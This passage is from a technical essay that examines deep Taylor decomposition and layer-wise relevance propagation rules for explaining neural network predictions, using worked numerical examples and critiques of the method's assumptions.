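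Montavon and colleagues write that in deep networks the function "may be unknown (although it may still exist)". Samek and colleagues explain in their later chapter that it does exist. The forward and backward passes are deterministic, so a layer's activations determine every activation and relevance above it. But the function is complicated, because it contains the rest of the forward pass up to the output and the backward pass back down. Expanding it directly would bring back the difficulties of expanding the whole network at once.

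Deep Taylor decomposition therefore replaces the true function with a relevance model, a simple function of a layer's activations that approximates the relevance of a neuron in the layer above. Montavon and colleagues gave their relevance models the same structure as the one-layer network so that they could reuse the rules they had already derived. They proposed two such models, only one of which requires training.

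### A relevance model fitted to data

The trained version, which they call the min-max model, approximates the relevance of neuron k by a sum of ReLU units:

R̂ₖ = Σⱼ yⱼ, with yⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢvᵢⱼ + aⱼ)

The difference from an ordinary layer is in the bias, which depends on the relevances Rₗ of the neurons higher up:

aⱼ = min(0, Σₗ Rₗvₗⱼ + dⱼ)

This bias makes a unit's relevance depend on context. For example, a unit that detects an edge is relevant to the class "cat" only if the higher layers have detected a cat in that place. Suppose that the inputs to a unit add up to 5, that d is −6, and that the relevance of one higher neuron is added to the bias with a weight of 1. If the higher neuron has no relevance, the bias is −6 and the unit outputs 0. With a relevance of 4, the bias rises to −2 and the unit outputs 3. With a relevance of 10, the bias reaches its maximum of 0 and the unit outputs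 5. Because the bias cannot be positive, relevance from higher layers can remove the inhibition but cannot activate the unit without input from below.

Training adjusts the weights v and the constants d to minimise the average squared difference between R̂ₖ and the true relevance Rₖ over the data. Since the bias is never positive, the w²-, z⁺- and zᴮ-rules apply to the fitted model, with v in place of the network's own weights, provided the bias stays fixed while the inputs move towards the root. The higher relevances depend on those inputs, but Montavon and colleagues assume that the dependence is weak.

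With this model, the map conserves relevance only up to the fitting error. The training problem may also be non-convex, so two runs can produce different models and therefore different maps. The shares in the fitted layer come from v, so that part of the map describes the fitted model rather than the network and is only as faithful as the fit.

### The training-free model

A large network can take weeks or months to train, and fitting another model for each neuron is impractical. The training-free model uses only the network's existing weights.

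Consider a group of detection neurons j that feed a pooling neuron k, which in turn feeds the detection neurons l of the next layer up. The pooling neuron computes an Lᵖ-norm of the activations xⱼ. This is their sum if p = 1, and it approaches their maximum as p grows. Suppose that the z⁺-rule has already passed relevance down from the neurons l:

Rₖ = Σₗ (xₖwₖₗ⁺ / Σₘ xₘwₘₗ⁺) Rₗ

Here m runs over all the pooling neurons that feed l. The activation xₖ appears in every numerator, so one can take it out of the sum:

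Rₖ = xₖ · dₖ, with dₖ = Σₗ (wₖₗ⁺Rₗ / Σₘ xₘwₘₗ⁺)

The pooled activation is itself the sum of the detection neurons' activations times a ratio, cₖ = xₖ / Σⱼ xⱼ. Substituting this gives

Rₖ = (Σⱼ xⱼ) · cₖ · dₖ

Everything so far is exact. The three factors are a plain sum, a pooling ratio cₖ, and a top-down term dₖ that carries context from the higher layers. The approximation is to treat cₖ and dₖ as constant when the activations xⱼ change.

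If they are constant, Rₖ is the pooling function of the one-layer network multiplied by a fixed number. The only admissible root is again the point where all the detection neurons are silent, and each neuron receives relevance in proportion to its activation:

Rⱼ = (xⱼ / Σₕ xₕ) Rₖ

The relevance of a detection neuron is then cₖdₖ · max(0, Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ), an ordinary ReLU neuron times a constant. The constant multiplies the numerator and the denominator of every share, so it cancels, and the one-layer rules carry over unchanged. Sixt and Landgraf point out that the constant also cancels in the formula for the root point. The higher layers therefore determine how much relevance a neuron distributes, but not where its root lies.

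### The arguments for constancy

The 2015 paper gives brief reasons for treating cₖ and dₖ as constants. The pooling ratio stays the same if all the activations in the pool double or if two of them swap values, and the top-down term depends mainly on the relevance in the higher layers. In the journal version, Montavon and colleagues argue that independent changes to single neurons in a large pool amount to many such swaps, which leave the ratio roughly unchanged. They also observe that xₖ enters the top-down term most directly through the denominator, where it is one term in a sum over many neurons.

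For sum-pooling, the ratio of the pooled output to the sum of the activations is always 1, so its constancy doesn't have to be assumed. Max-pooling is a harder case. If two neurons in a pool have activations of 3 and 1, the maximum is 3 and the ratio is 3/4. Treating this ratio as constant gives the first neuron three quarters of the relevance and the second one quarter. But a small change in the second neuron doesn't affect the maximum, so a Taylor expansion of the maximum itself would give all the relevance to the first.

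Both rules for max-pooling are in use. The original LRP paper uses winner-take-all, as does *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which applies LRP to networks split into a positive and a negative stream. Montavon and colleagues recommend the proportional rule in their 2017 tutorial because it keeps the explanation continuous. With winner-take-all, all the relevance jumps from one neuron to another when the second becomes more active than the first.

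The ratio is constant from (3, 1) to the root at zero because that path only rescales the activations. The two rules still disagree because a Taylor expansion uses the slope in each direction separately. If only the second activation rises, from 1 to 2, the ratio falls from 3/4 to 3/5. The approximation leaves out this change, and so it also leaves out the difference between taking a maximum and taking a sum.

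### Why the hidden layers need the z⁺-rule

The tutorial puts the assumption in a simpler form. It supposes that the relevance of any neuron is its activation times a positive constant:

Rₖ = xₖcₖ

The symbol cₖ now stands for the whole factor, including the context from above. Multiplying the neuron's weights and bias by cₖ gives what the tutorial calls a relevance neuron, a ReLU neuron whose output is the relevance. Expanding it with the z⁺-rule gives the neurons in the layer below a relevance of the same form, Rⱼ = xⱼcⱼ, where

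cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ⁺ · (xₖ / Σₕ xₕwₕₖ⁺) · cₖ

This formula is the basis for an argument by induction. At the output, the relevance is the activation, so the factor is exactly 1. If the factors in one layer are roughly constant, those in the layer below should be roughly constant too, because the activation xⱼ affects cⱼ only indirectly, "diluted by two nested sums". The expansion can then continue down to the first layer.

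For the induction to work, the rule in each hidden layer must produce relevances equal to the activation times a positive factor. The w²-rule does not meet this requirement because it can give relevance to an input whose activation is zero. For example, if a neuron has weights of 1 and −1, inputs of 3 and 0, and an output and relevance of 3, the w²-rule gives 1.5 to each input. The zᴮ-rule can also give relevance to an input of zero. The z-rule produces a multiple of the activation, but the factor may be negative.

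Montavon and colleagues conclude that with the training-free model, every layer except the first must use the z⁺-rule. The first layer is exempt because there is nothing below it to expand. It can use the zᴮ-rule for pixels or the w²-rule for unrestricted inputs.

This argument for the z⁺-rule differs from the one based on non-negative inputs. It justifies the rule on grounds of tractability, because the rule keeps relevance in a form that the next expansion can handle. It is also less restrictive than the 2015 paper suggests. Samek and colleagues apply the same induction to the γ-rule, a variant that favours positive weights without ignoring negative ones, and say that a similar argument covers the z-rule and the ε-rule. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) extends the argument to networks that compare two inputs. In these networks, relevance belongs to a pair of neurons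 and equals the product of their activations times a factor that the paper again calls locally approximately constant.

None of these versions bounds the error. Each step of the induction assumes that one factor is approximately constant and concludes that the next one is too, with no limit on how much the approximation may have worsened. In a sixteen-layer network, this step repeats more than a dozen times.

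### A case where the factor is not constant

A network small enough to solve exactly shows what the assumption leaves out. Two hidden neurons with activations x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 feed an output neuron with weights 1 and −1. The output is 3 − 1 = 2, and its relevance is also 2. The z⁺-rule ignores the negative weight and assigns all the relevance to the first neuron. Dividing that relevance by the neuron's activation gives the factor c₁ = 2/3.

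The relevance model for this neuron is therefore (2/3)x₁. Its true relevance is the amount the output neuron distributes, which is x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger. The two functions agree at the actual activations but generally not elsewhere. With x₂ held at 1, if x₁ falls to 2, the true relevance is 1 and the model gives 1.33; the true relevance reaches zero at x₁ = 1, whereas the model reaches zero only at x₁ = 0. The model also doesn't depend on x₂, although raising x₂ lowers the true relevance by the same amount.

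The factor varies because c₁ equals (x₁ − x₂)/x₁. The denominator is the sum that the journal version discusses. The numerator is the relevance of the neuron above. It also rises with x₁, but the argument about a many-term denominator does not cover this.

The error affects the explanation one layer further down. Suppose the hidden neurons receive two non-negative inputs, u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 1, with x₁ = 2u₁ + u₂ and x₂ = u₂. The output is then 2u₁ + u₂ − u₂ = 2u₁, so the second input has no influence on it. The z⁺-rule nevertheless splits the first neuron's relevance in the ratio 2 to 1 and gives u₂ a third of the total, 0.67. Expanding the true relevance, 2u₁, would have given everything to u₁.

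Dilution does not remove the problem in a larger network. With 100 copies of each hidden neuron, silencing one excitatory neuron changes the factor only from 0.667 to 0.663, so the factor is nearly constant in the sense that the tutorial describes. But the second input still receives a third of the relevance, because a change in u₂ changes all 200 neurons together, and the factor changes with them. The dilution argument concerns one neuron that changes by itself, whereas neurons in a real network share inputs, and the next expansion varies those inputs.

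Sixt and Landgraf restate the constancy condition as an explicit assumption of the theory. They object that no single constant can hold for all inputs, since a different input can produce a totally different output. They allow that a local constant could be correct if the root stays in the same linear region as the actual activations. In the small network, staying in the same region is not enough, because c₁ changes throughout the region where x₁ exceeds x₂, even though the gradient there is the same.

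The z-rule gives the hidden neurons relevances of 3 and −1. These are their activations times 1 and −1, and both factors are constant across the region. One layer down, the rule assigns 2 to u₁ and 0 to u₂. So in this network the assumption holds exactly for the z-rule but fails for the z⁺-rule, the rule it was introduced to support.

The example contains a perfect cancellation, which may be rare in trained networks. It shows that the approximation can fail without any sign of failure in the map, where all the relevances are non-negative and add up to 2. How often this happens in practice has to be measured.

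### Positive biases and normalisation layers

Apart from the relevance model, the derivation also assumes that no bias is positive, but many networks built for accuracy have positive biases. Montavon and colleagues treat such a bias as an extra neuron by adding max(0, bⱼ) to the denominator of the z⁺- or zᴮ-rule. For example, a neuron with positive contributions of 2 and 1 and a bias of 1 outputs 4. If its relevance is also 4, its inputs receive 2 and 1, and the remaining 1 goes to the bias instead of reaching the pixels. If every neuron lost a quarter of its relevance like this, about 6 per cent would be left after ten layers.

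Samek and colleagues therefore write conservation with an "approximately equal" sign. The tutorial recommends avoiding the problem during training, by forcing biases to be zero or negative and by choosing sum-pooling or average-pooling over max-pooling. That advice does not help with a network that is already trained, although the 2015 paper presents the ability to explain downloaded, pre-trained networks as an advantage of the method. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) still describes the handling of biases as central to conservation and as one of the differences between LRP variants.

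The derivation also does not cover normalisation layers, which rescale activations to keep them in a convenient range. In 2015, Montavon and colleagues bypassed these layers on the backward pass, so the network they explained was slightly different from the one that made the prediction. A later and cleaner solution works for batch normalisation, which after training only multiplies and shifts each activation by fixed numbers. One can absorb those numbers into the weights and biases of the neighbouring layer before applying LRP, without changing the network's output. The resulting biases can still be positive.

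Layer normalisation is harder because it divides by a standard deviation computed from the current activations. *Hidden Monotonicity* describes merging such layers into adjacent ones as common practice. According to the sensor-fusion paper, a common workaround is to assume that the variance is locally constant. Like the training-free model, this assumption treats a factor that depends on the activations as a constant so that the rest is easy to expand.

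### What the 2015 experiments measured

Montavon and colleagues tested the method on networks that met the theory's conditions to different degrees:

| Network | Biases | Relevance function | Conservation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, digits | zero or negative | exact | proved | measured |
| Two layers, min-max model | zero or negative | fitted | up to fitting error | measured |
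| Two layers, training-free model | zero or negative | approximated | exact by construction | measured |
| CaffeNet and GoogLeNet | unconstrained | approximated | reduced by positive biases | heatmaps only |

The one-layer network was the 400-neuron digit detector on which ordinary Taylor decomposition had lost much of the relevance. Its images were 28 × 56 pixels and showed a target digit next to a distractor digit from 4 to 9, though some had no target. The network was trained to output 100 or 0 rather than class labels, so all positive examples had about the same amount of relevance to distribute. The zᴮ-rule used −0.5 and 1.5, the pixel values for black and white, as its bounds.

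For each test image, the researchers plotted the network's output against the sum of the pixel relevances, and they counted how often each relevance value occurred. With the w²- and zᴮ-rules, the sums matched the outputs and no pixel had negative relevance. The proofs for one-layer networks guarantee both results, so the plots confirm that the code was correct but add little to the theory. The proofs do not cover how the heatmaps differed: the w²-rule's maps were blurred and did not line up well with the digits, while the zᴮ-rule's maps were also blurred but covered the digits completely and followed their shapes.

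The first layer of the two-layer network summed 400 detection neurons in groups of four into 100 units, and the second summed another 400 into the output. The z⁺-rule redistributed relevance through the top layer, and the zᴮ-rule redistributed it onto the pixels. Maps from the min-max model were nearly conservative, and those from the training-free model were fully conservative. Neither model's maps contained negative relevance. Ordinary Taylor decomposition of the whole network again lost relevance, and sensitivity analysis assigned some relevance to the distractor and the empty border.

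These measurements cannot test the constancy assumption. Each neuron's shares add up to one whether or not cₖ and dₖ are constant, and with the z⁺- and zᴮ-rules they are never negative. The map would therefore pass both checks even if a relevance model were badly wrong, as in the network with the cancelled input. The pooling ratio was not relevant, because the network used only sum-pooling.

In the journal version, the min-max and training-free models produced heatmaps of similar quality, and Montavon and colleagues take this to suggest that the approximations are valid in practice. The result gives some support, since the min-max model had learned to predict the true relevances. But it was trained to match their values on real images, whereas a Taylor expansion depends on slopes and on the position of the root, and activations at the root may not resemble those from any image. Both models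 also used the zᴮ-rule on the pixels, which would make their heatmaps somewhat similar anyway. Varying the activations and measuring how much the factors changed would have been a direct test.

The evidence for CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, two large classifiers trained on photographs from the ImageNet competition, is visual. The 2015 paper shows heatmaps for eight images from public collections. The relevance falls on a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head, the flame above some matches, and both frogs in another picture. The heatmaps are worse for sheep against a background of the same colour and a scooter in a busy street, where much of the relevance falls on the background. The paper reports no quality measure for these maps and refers to a separate study for quantitative comparisons.

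Montavon and colleagues also note that the two networks' heatmaps look much alike, and take this as a favourable sign that the method does not depend on the architecture. But the heatmaps would also look alike if they reflected mainly the image and only slightly the network, and a handful of pictures is too few to distinguish these explanations.

The supplement compares the derived rules with the older LRP rules on all these networks. The older rules needed different settings for each network. With α = 2 and β = 1, for example, the heatmaps were good for CaffeNet, too sparse for GoogLeNet and full of negative relevance for the digits. The derived rules gave similar-looking heatmaps throughout without tuning. However, the older rules produced sharper heatmaps and placed less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge this "superiority of LRP on these particular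 aspects" and leave the reason for it to future work.

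## Which rules came before the theory, and which came out of it?

In July 2015, five months before deep Taylor decomposition appeared, Bach and colleagues published the LRP rules that produced the sharper heatmaps in the 2015 comparison. By September, members of the same group had released a quantitative test of LRP heatmaps. The theorists therefore started with a family of rules and evidence that some of them worked. In the journal version, Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that the older rules scored well in tests, and they credit an earlier conserving method that Landecker and colleagues applied to hierarchical networks in 2013.

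### The order of publication

| Rule | First published | Taylor derivation | Left to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule (LRP-0) | July 2015 | December 2015 | nothing |
| ε-rule | July 2015 | 2019 | ε |
| α1β0 (z⁺-rule) | July 2015, as a setting of the αβ-rule | December 2015 | nothing |
| αβ-rule with other settings, such as α2β1 | July 2015 | none | α, which fixes β |
| w²-rule | December 2015 | December 2015 | nothing |
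| zᴮ-rule | December 2015 | December 2015 | nothing, once the pixel range is known |
| LRP-all, for gates in recurrent networks | 2017 | 2019 | nothing |
| γ-rule | 2019 | 2019 | γ |

Only the w²- and zᴮ-rules came out of the theory in 2015, and in a deep network both apply just to the first layer. The rule derived for all other layers was already in the July paper.

The theory still went beyond the July paper by deriving a specific value, α = 1, without reference to any heatmap. The αβ-rule allows any α from 1 upwards, and users typically chose α and ε so that the heatmaps "have the desired quality", as Montavon and colleagues put it in their supplement. Someone who wanted only to justify existing practice would have tried to derive α = 2, β = 1, the setting that suited CaffeNet.

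The ε-rule is a more doubtful case. The December paper links it to the theory only through the extra terms in the zᴮ-rule's denominator. A closer connection is through the bias, which Bach and colleagues include in the denominator and the derived z-rule leaves out. For a neuron with a bias of −1, leaving it out makes the denominator larger by 1, as the ε-rule does with ε = 1. The derived z-rule is therefore the ε-rule with each neuron's ε set to the size of its bias.

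### Why α2β1 stayed outside

Neuron A from the one-layer network shows what happens if one tries to derive α2β1. It has inputs (2, 1, 1), weights (2, −1, 1), a bias of −1 and an output of 3, which is also its relevance. With the bias left out of its denominators, α2β1 splits twice that relevance, 6, between the two excitatory inputs in the ratio 4 to 1 and assigns −3 to the inhibitory input, so the shares are (4.8, −3, 1.2).

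Dividing each share by its weight and subtracting the result from the input gives the root point behind these shares, (−0.4, −2, −0.2). The pre-activation there is −0.8 + 2 − 0.2 − 1 = 0, so it is a root, but a ReLU layer could not produce it because ReLU outputs are never negative. Other inputs can give a root that a ReLU layer could produce. If the second input is 3 instead of 1, the neuron outputs 1, the shares are (1.6, −1, 0.4), and the root is (1.2, 2, 0.6).

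The rule thus has an admissible root only for some inputs. Montavon and colleagues wanted a search segment that stays in the domain for every input, which α2β1 does not provide. Their positivity condition also excludes α2β1.

In a later table of rules, Samek and colleagues mark the αβ-rule as outside deep Taylor decomposition except at α = 1, β = 0. They also exclude the flat rule, which gives every input the same share and is used to lower a heatmap's resolution. For neuron A, however, equal shares of 1 correspond to the root (1.5, 2, 0), which is also admissible. The flat rule's roots leave the domain when a positive weight is small, because the input must then decrease a lot to account for its share. These two rules are outside the theory in the sense that neither has a recipe that gives an admissible root for all inputs.

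### One relevance model for LRP-0, ε and γ

The 2019 overview, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, extended the theory to the ε-rule and introduced the γ-rule together with its derivation. Samek and colleagues set out the same argument in their chapter. It starts from the same relevance model as the tutorial, Rⱼ = xⱼcⱼ with a constant cⱼ. For an expansion around any point x̃ where the neuron is active, the first-order term for input i is

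(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · wᵢⱼ · cⱼ

The three rules differ only in the choice of x̃. The derivation no longer requires x̃ to be a root, so "reference point" is a better name for it.

For LRP-0 the reference point is the origin, or a point infinitesimally close to it. For the ε-rule it lies on the line between the origin and the actual input:

x̃ = δ · x, with δ = ε / (xⱼ + ε)

Here xⱼ is the neuron's activation. The input then differs from the reference point by (1 − δ)xᵢ, which equals xᵢ · xⱼ / (xⱼ + ε). Multiplying by the slope and writing Rⱼ for xⱼcⱼ gives the ε-rule:

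Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / (xⱼ + ε)) Rⱼ

The neuron is still active at this reference point, so part of its relevance stays in the zero-order term. Without a bias, that part is the fraction δ. The neuron from the first section, with inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −2 and an output of 4, lost half its relevance when ε was 4. In the Taylor reading, δ is 4/8, the reference point is (1, 0.5), and the neuron's output there is 3 − 1 = 2. The expansion does not attribute this output of 2 to the inputs, because it is already present at the reference point.

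The fraction of relevance lost depends on how active the neuron is. With ε = 1, a neuron with an activation of 9 loses a tenth of its relevance, while one with an activation of 0.1 loses about nine tenths. This is how the rule removes weak or contradictory contributions from a map. In 2015, losing relevance was considered a flaw in the ordinary Taylor decomposition of a whole network, but Samek and colleagues now describe some rules as dissipating relevance "by design", to separate signal from noise.

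The Taylor interpretation of the ε-rule holds for neurons without a bias, but for neurons with a negative bias it holds only if ε is at least as large as the bias's magnitude. For neuron A and ε = 1, δ is 1/4 and the reference point is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which is the root of the z-rule. If ε is smaller than 1, the reference point moves past the root, to where the neuron is off and its slope is zero.

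For the γ-rule, the search runs from the actual input in a direction that lowers the exciting inputs faster than the others:

vᵢ = xᵢ(1 + γ) if wᵢⱼ is positive, and vᵢ = xᵢ otherwise

With γ = 1, neuron A has the search direction (4, 1, 2). Multiplying by the weights gives 8, −1 and 2, which add up to 9. The neuron has a relevance of 3 to distribute, so each input receives a third of its product: (2.67, −0.33, 0.67). The root is the input minus a third of the direction, or (0.67, 0.67, 0.33). (These figures leave the bias out of the denominator, as in the 2015 derivations. The overview's own formula includes it.)

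The γ-rule equals the z-rule at γ = 0 and approaches the z⁺-rule as γ grows without limit, so it connects two rules that the 2015 paper treated separately. For neuron A, the inhibiting input receives −3 / (4 + 5γ), which is −0.75 at γ = 0, −0.33 at γ = 1 and −0.06 at γ = 10.

All three rules can produce negative relevance, so the 2019 derivation drops the 2015 paper's positivity requirement. That requirement was the reason for preferring the z⁺-rule to the z-rule. Without it, the theory no longer determines a single rule for the hidden layers and instead allows a continuous range, with the two 2015 rules as endpoints.

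### Does a nearer reference point settle the matter?

Samek and colleagues propose nearness to the data, in place of positivity, as the reason for choosing a reference point. LRP-0's reference point, like the roots near the origin discussed earlier, is far from the actual data. The ε-rule moves the reference point closer, and the γ-rule places it at the hinge of the ReLU, relatively near the input. They argue that a nearer point puts the explanation in a better context. They add that all these reference points have positive coordinates, which suits layers that receive ReLU activations.

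The idea is the same as with the blurred building, and one could accept it before seeing a heatmap, but it does not lead to the γ-rule. For neuron A, the distance between input and root is 1.84 at γ = 0, 1.53 at γ = 1 and 1.34 in the limit of the z⁺-rule. For any neuron with an exciting and an inhibiting input that are both active, the distance shrinks steadily as γ increases, so choosing a nearer root always means choosing a larger γ, and no particular value is the best. For neuron A, the w²-rule's root is even nearer, at 1.22, and for this input it has no negative coordinates either.

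Nearness is an even worse guide to choosing ε. As ε increases, the reference point moves towards the actual input. In the limit the two coincide, so the zero-order term holds all the relevance and the map is empty. A sensible ε must balance nearness against the amount of relevance that remains to be explained, but the theory includes no rule for weighing the two.

The case for a moderate γ is mostly practical. Samek and colleagues write that stacks of convolutional layers, which apply small filters across an image, are strongly nonlinear, and that it can be difficult to identify each pixel's separate positive or negative effect. Favouring positive contributions spreads relevance over whole features instead. But they find that α1β0 tends to give maps with "somewhat too low selectivity" for typical image classifiers. An intermediate γ avoids both problems, though judging this requires looking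 at maps.

### Different rules for different layers

The overview recommends using several rules in the same network: LRP-0 in the upper layers, the ε-rule in the middle, the γ-rule in the lower layers and the zᴮ-rule for pixels. LRP-0 stays close to the gradient, which does little harm near the output because the function is simple there. Further down, LRP-0's maps become noisy, and the ε-rule filters out some of the noise.

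The choice of rules also depends on who will read the map. The overview advises users to consider which kind of explanation people find most understandable, as well as the properties of the layers. Samek and colleagues suggest that if an objective measure of quality is available, users can try many combinations of rules and settings and keep the best, as they would when tuning any other machine-learning method.

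In their examples, how well a rule worked depended on the task. The ε-rule worked well on a network that classifies text. The α1β0 rule, too unselective for ordinary image classification, was very effective for deciding which parts of a network to prune. To explain a network that answers questions about pictures of coloured blocks and spheres, they used the ε-rule with ε = 0.001 for the question and α1β0 for the image, because α1β0 had done better than a mixture of rules in earlier experiments. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they recommend starting with α1β0 in every hidden layer, partly because it has no setting to adjust.

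Used this way, deep Taylor decomposition shows what each rule assumes, but users still choose between the rules by testing or by taste. Knowing the assumptions is useful. For example, a user who knows that LRP-0 compares a layer's activations with a reference point where they are all zero can see why the rule might go wrong. All the networks concerned already had LRP rules, so a better test of the theory is what it produces for a model that LRP did not cover. In each case, it matters whether the derivation fixed the rule before anyone could have inspected its heatmaps, and whether it left a number to tune.

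### Anomaly detectors and clusters

One-class models learn only from normal data and give a new point a high score if it lies far from the stored examples. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon applied deep Taylor decomposition to them in *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (2018). One can rewrite the score as a two-layer neural network, although the models are not neural networks themselves. The first layer computes the squared distance from the point to each stored example, and the second takes a soft minimum, so the nearest examples count most.

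The expansion of the first layer differs from the ReLU case. A squared distance ‖x − u‖² is zero only at the stored example u, where its slopes are also zero, so the first-order terms vanish and the second-order terms make up the entire value. In most functions second-order terms mix several inputs, but here they separate into one term, (xᵢ − uᵢ)², for each input. If the nearest example is at (0, 0) and the new point is at (3, 1), the squared distance is 10, of which the first input receives 9 and the second 1. There was no favoured LRP rule for these models that the derivation could have been built to match, and the split has no setting to tune. The width of the neighbourhood that counts as near is part of the anomaly detector.

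Kauffmann and colleagues treated clustering in a similar way in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019). The k-means algorithm assigns a point to the nearest of several centres. The evidence for a cluster is how much closer its centre is than the nearest competitor, measured in squared distances. The squared terms in x cancel in this difference, which leaves a linear function. With the cluster's own centre at (4, 2) and a competitor at (0, 0), for example, the evidence is

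8x₁ + 4x₂ − 20

A layer of such functions, followed by a soft minimum over the competing clusters, reproduces the clustering exactly without retraining. Relevance passes first to the competing clusters that came closest to being chosen, and then to the input features that separate them from the chosen cluster.

A linear function is easy to expand but has a line of roots. In the example, the point (4, 1) has evidence of 16. The midpoint between the two centres, (2, 1), is a root, and it assigns all 16 to the first feature. The nearest root is (2.4, 0.2), which assigns 12.8 to the first feature and 3.2 to the second. Rewriting the model as a network does not determine which root to use. If the original algorithm was plain k-means, the sharpness of the soft minimum is also an open choice, because k-means assigns each point to a single cluster and has no such parameter. So the theory came before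 practice here too, but it determined less than it did for anomalies.

A more recent extension, *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025), rewrites classifiers such as k-nearest neighbours as networks of linear units and pooling layers. It makes the open choice of reference point explicit through an adjustable parameter, η. In the clustering example, such a parameter could move the reference point along the line between the two roots. The halfway point, (2.2, 0.6), is also a root and splits the evidence into 14.4 and 1.6. Moving the reference point therefore changes the explanation smoothly, while every version remains an exact expansion of the same function. The derivation fixes the form of the rule in advance, but the value of η has to be chosen by testing.

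### Gates in recurrent networks

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) process sequences such as sentences. They contain gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal to control how much of it passes. The rules for ReLU layers do not cover products of two neurons, and by 2019 researchers had proposed three ways to divide a product's relevance between them. In 2017, Arras and colleagues assigned all of it to the signal, a rule later called LRP-all. Ding and colleagues divided it in proportion to the two activations, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues divided it equally.

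Arras and colleagues justified their rule informally, on the grounds that a gate works like a connection weight and weights receive no relevance of their own. The gate still influences the result, because a closed gate makes the product small and so reduces the relevance that reaches the product. The proportional rule has the defect that its shares can be larger than the relevance being divided, because signals can be negative. With a gate at 0.5 and a signal of −0.4, the gate receives 5 times the relevance and the signal receives −4 times.

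The Taylor derivation followed in 2019. Samek and colleagues present it for a gate with a sigmoid function, which is always above 0, and a signal with a tanh function, which runs from −1 to 1. The relevance model is

R = c · sigm(z_g) · tanh(z_s)

where z_g and z_s are the pre-activations of the gate and the signal. The nearest root keeps the gate at its actual value and sets the signal to zero. The gate has not moved, so it receives nothing, and the signal receives everything.

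The result holds for every root, not only the nearest one. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so z_s = 0 at every root. The slope with respect to the gate contains the factor tanh(z_s), which is then also zero, so the gate's first-order term vanishes. Expanding around a root therefore cannot produce either the equal or the proportional split. The theory determines the rule here, provided that one expands in terms of pre-activations around a root and keeps only the first-order terms.

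The expansion is less exact about the size of the signal's share. Because tanh is nearly linear around zero, the first-order term exceeds the true relevance by only about one per cent for z_s = 0.2. For z_s = 2 it is more than twice the true relevance, because tanh has levelled off and is only 0.96 there. LRP-all passes on the true relevance in both cases, so it uses the expansion to determine which input receives the relevance and conservation to determine how much. With a ReLU signal, the first-order term would equal the true relevance exactly.

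The rule has nothing to tune, but it did not come from the theory, since its authors had already been using it for two years when they published the derivation. According to Samek and colleagues, it did clearly better than its two rivals on standard LSTMs. The other rules can do better on some customised LSTMs. This is a difficulty for the derivation if those networks still have sigmoid gates, because the same argument would apply to them.

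### Attention and combined sensors

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention to combine information from different positions in a text. Attention scores each position, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one using a softmax function, and multiplies the weights by the values stored at those positions. *AttnLRP* (2024) derives LRP rules for these operations within deep Taylor decomposition.

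The softmax poses a problem that none of the earlier models had. Its outputs are always above zero, so it has no root point at all. *AttnLRP* expands it around the actual scores instead, and treats whatever the slopes do not account for as a constant, like a bias. If xᵢ is a score, sᵢ the resulting weight and Rᵢ the relevance of that weight, the score receives

xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

Suppose two scores, 2 and 0, give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the first weight has a relevance of 1. The first score then receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24, the second receives nothing, and the remaining 0.76 goes to the constant. The slope is small because the softmax is already close to its maximum.

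For the product of weights and values, *AttnLRP* gives half of the relevance to each factor. This is the equal split that the LSTM derivation ruled out. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, and an expansion around such a point gives everything to that factor, so no root leads to equal shares. Around the actual values, by contrast, both factors have the same first-order term, and equal shares follow. Two derivations within the same framework thus support opposite rules for a product, because one expands around a root and the other does not. (How one groups the factors also matters when there are more than two.)

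The attention rules have no setting to tune, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. It is harder to determine whether the theory fixed the rules before they were tested, because the derivations appear in the same paper as the experiments in which the rules outperform earlier methods. However, the requirement of a root, the starting point of the 2015 theory, could not have produced these rules.

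*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition* (2025) moves further from the original scheme. It studies self-driving car networks that combine several sensors, such as a camera and a laser scanner, and aims to divide a prediction between the sensors rather than between pixels. It treats each layer as linear around its actual activations, so that each sensor's part can pass through separately. If the camera contributes 3 to a neuron, the scanner 2 and the bias −1, the neuron outputs 4, and the two sensors' parts continue as 3 and 2.

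This scheme requires no search for a root and has no γ or η to adjust. The free choice is how to treat the bias of −1. One can keep it as a third part that belongs to neither sensor, or divide it in the ratio 3 to 2, which would leave the camera with 2.4 and the scanner with 1.6. The linear approximation is the same either way, so it gives no reason to prefer one option to the other.

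## Are the root points valid places to expand the function?

A Taylor expansion takes the function's slopes from the root point and applies them to the actual input. Sixt and Landgraf object that in deep Taylor decomposition these slopes are often wrong for the input, because the root point lies outside the input's linear region.

The one-layer network from the derivations shows that an expansion can miss part of the output when a neuron switches off between the input and the root point. The network adds the outputs of neuron A, max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1), and neuron B, max(0, x₂ + x₃ − 1). At the input (2, 1, 1), both neurons are active, the output is 4 and the network's slopes are (2, 0, 2). On the straight line from this input to the origin, neuron B switches off halfway. The output reaches zero three quarters of the way along, at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), where the slopes come only from neuron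 A and are (2, −1, 1). Expanding the whole network around this point gives relevances of 3, −0.75 and 0.75, which add up to 3. B's output of 1 is left in the residual.

A better root is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where both neurons reach zero. With the slopes (2, 0, 2), it gives relevances of 3, 0 and 1, which add up to 4. But such a root exists only where the boundaries of all the active neurons meet. Four planes in three dimensions generally have no point in common, so a one-layer network with more active neurons than inputs usually has no such root.

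### Negative biases and the origin

Montavon and colleagues rule out positive biases so that the origin is a root of the network, which in their view makes standard Taylor decomposition applicable. Sixt and Landgraf give a counterexample in which every bias is −1. The origin is still a root of this network, but the gradient there is zero, so any input with a positive output must lie in a different linear region.

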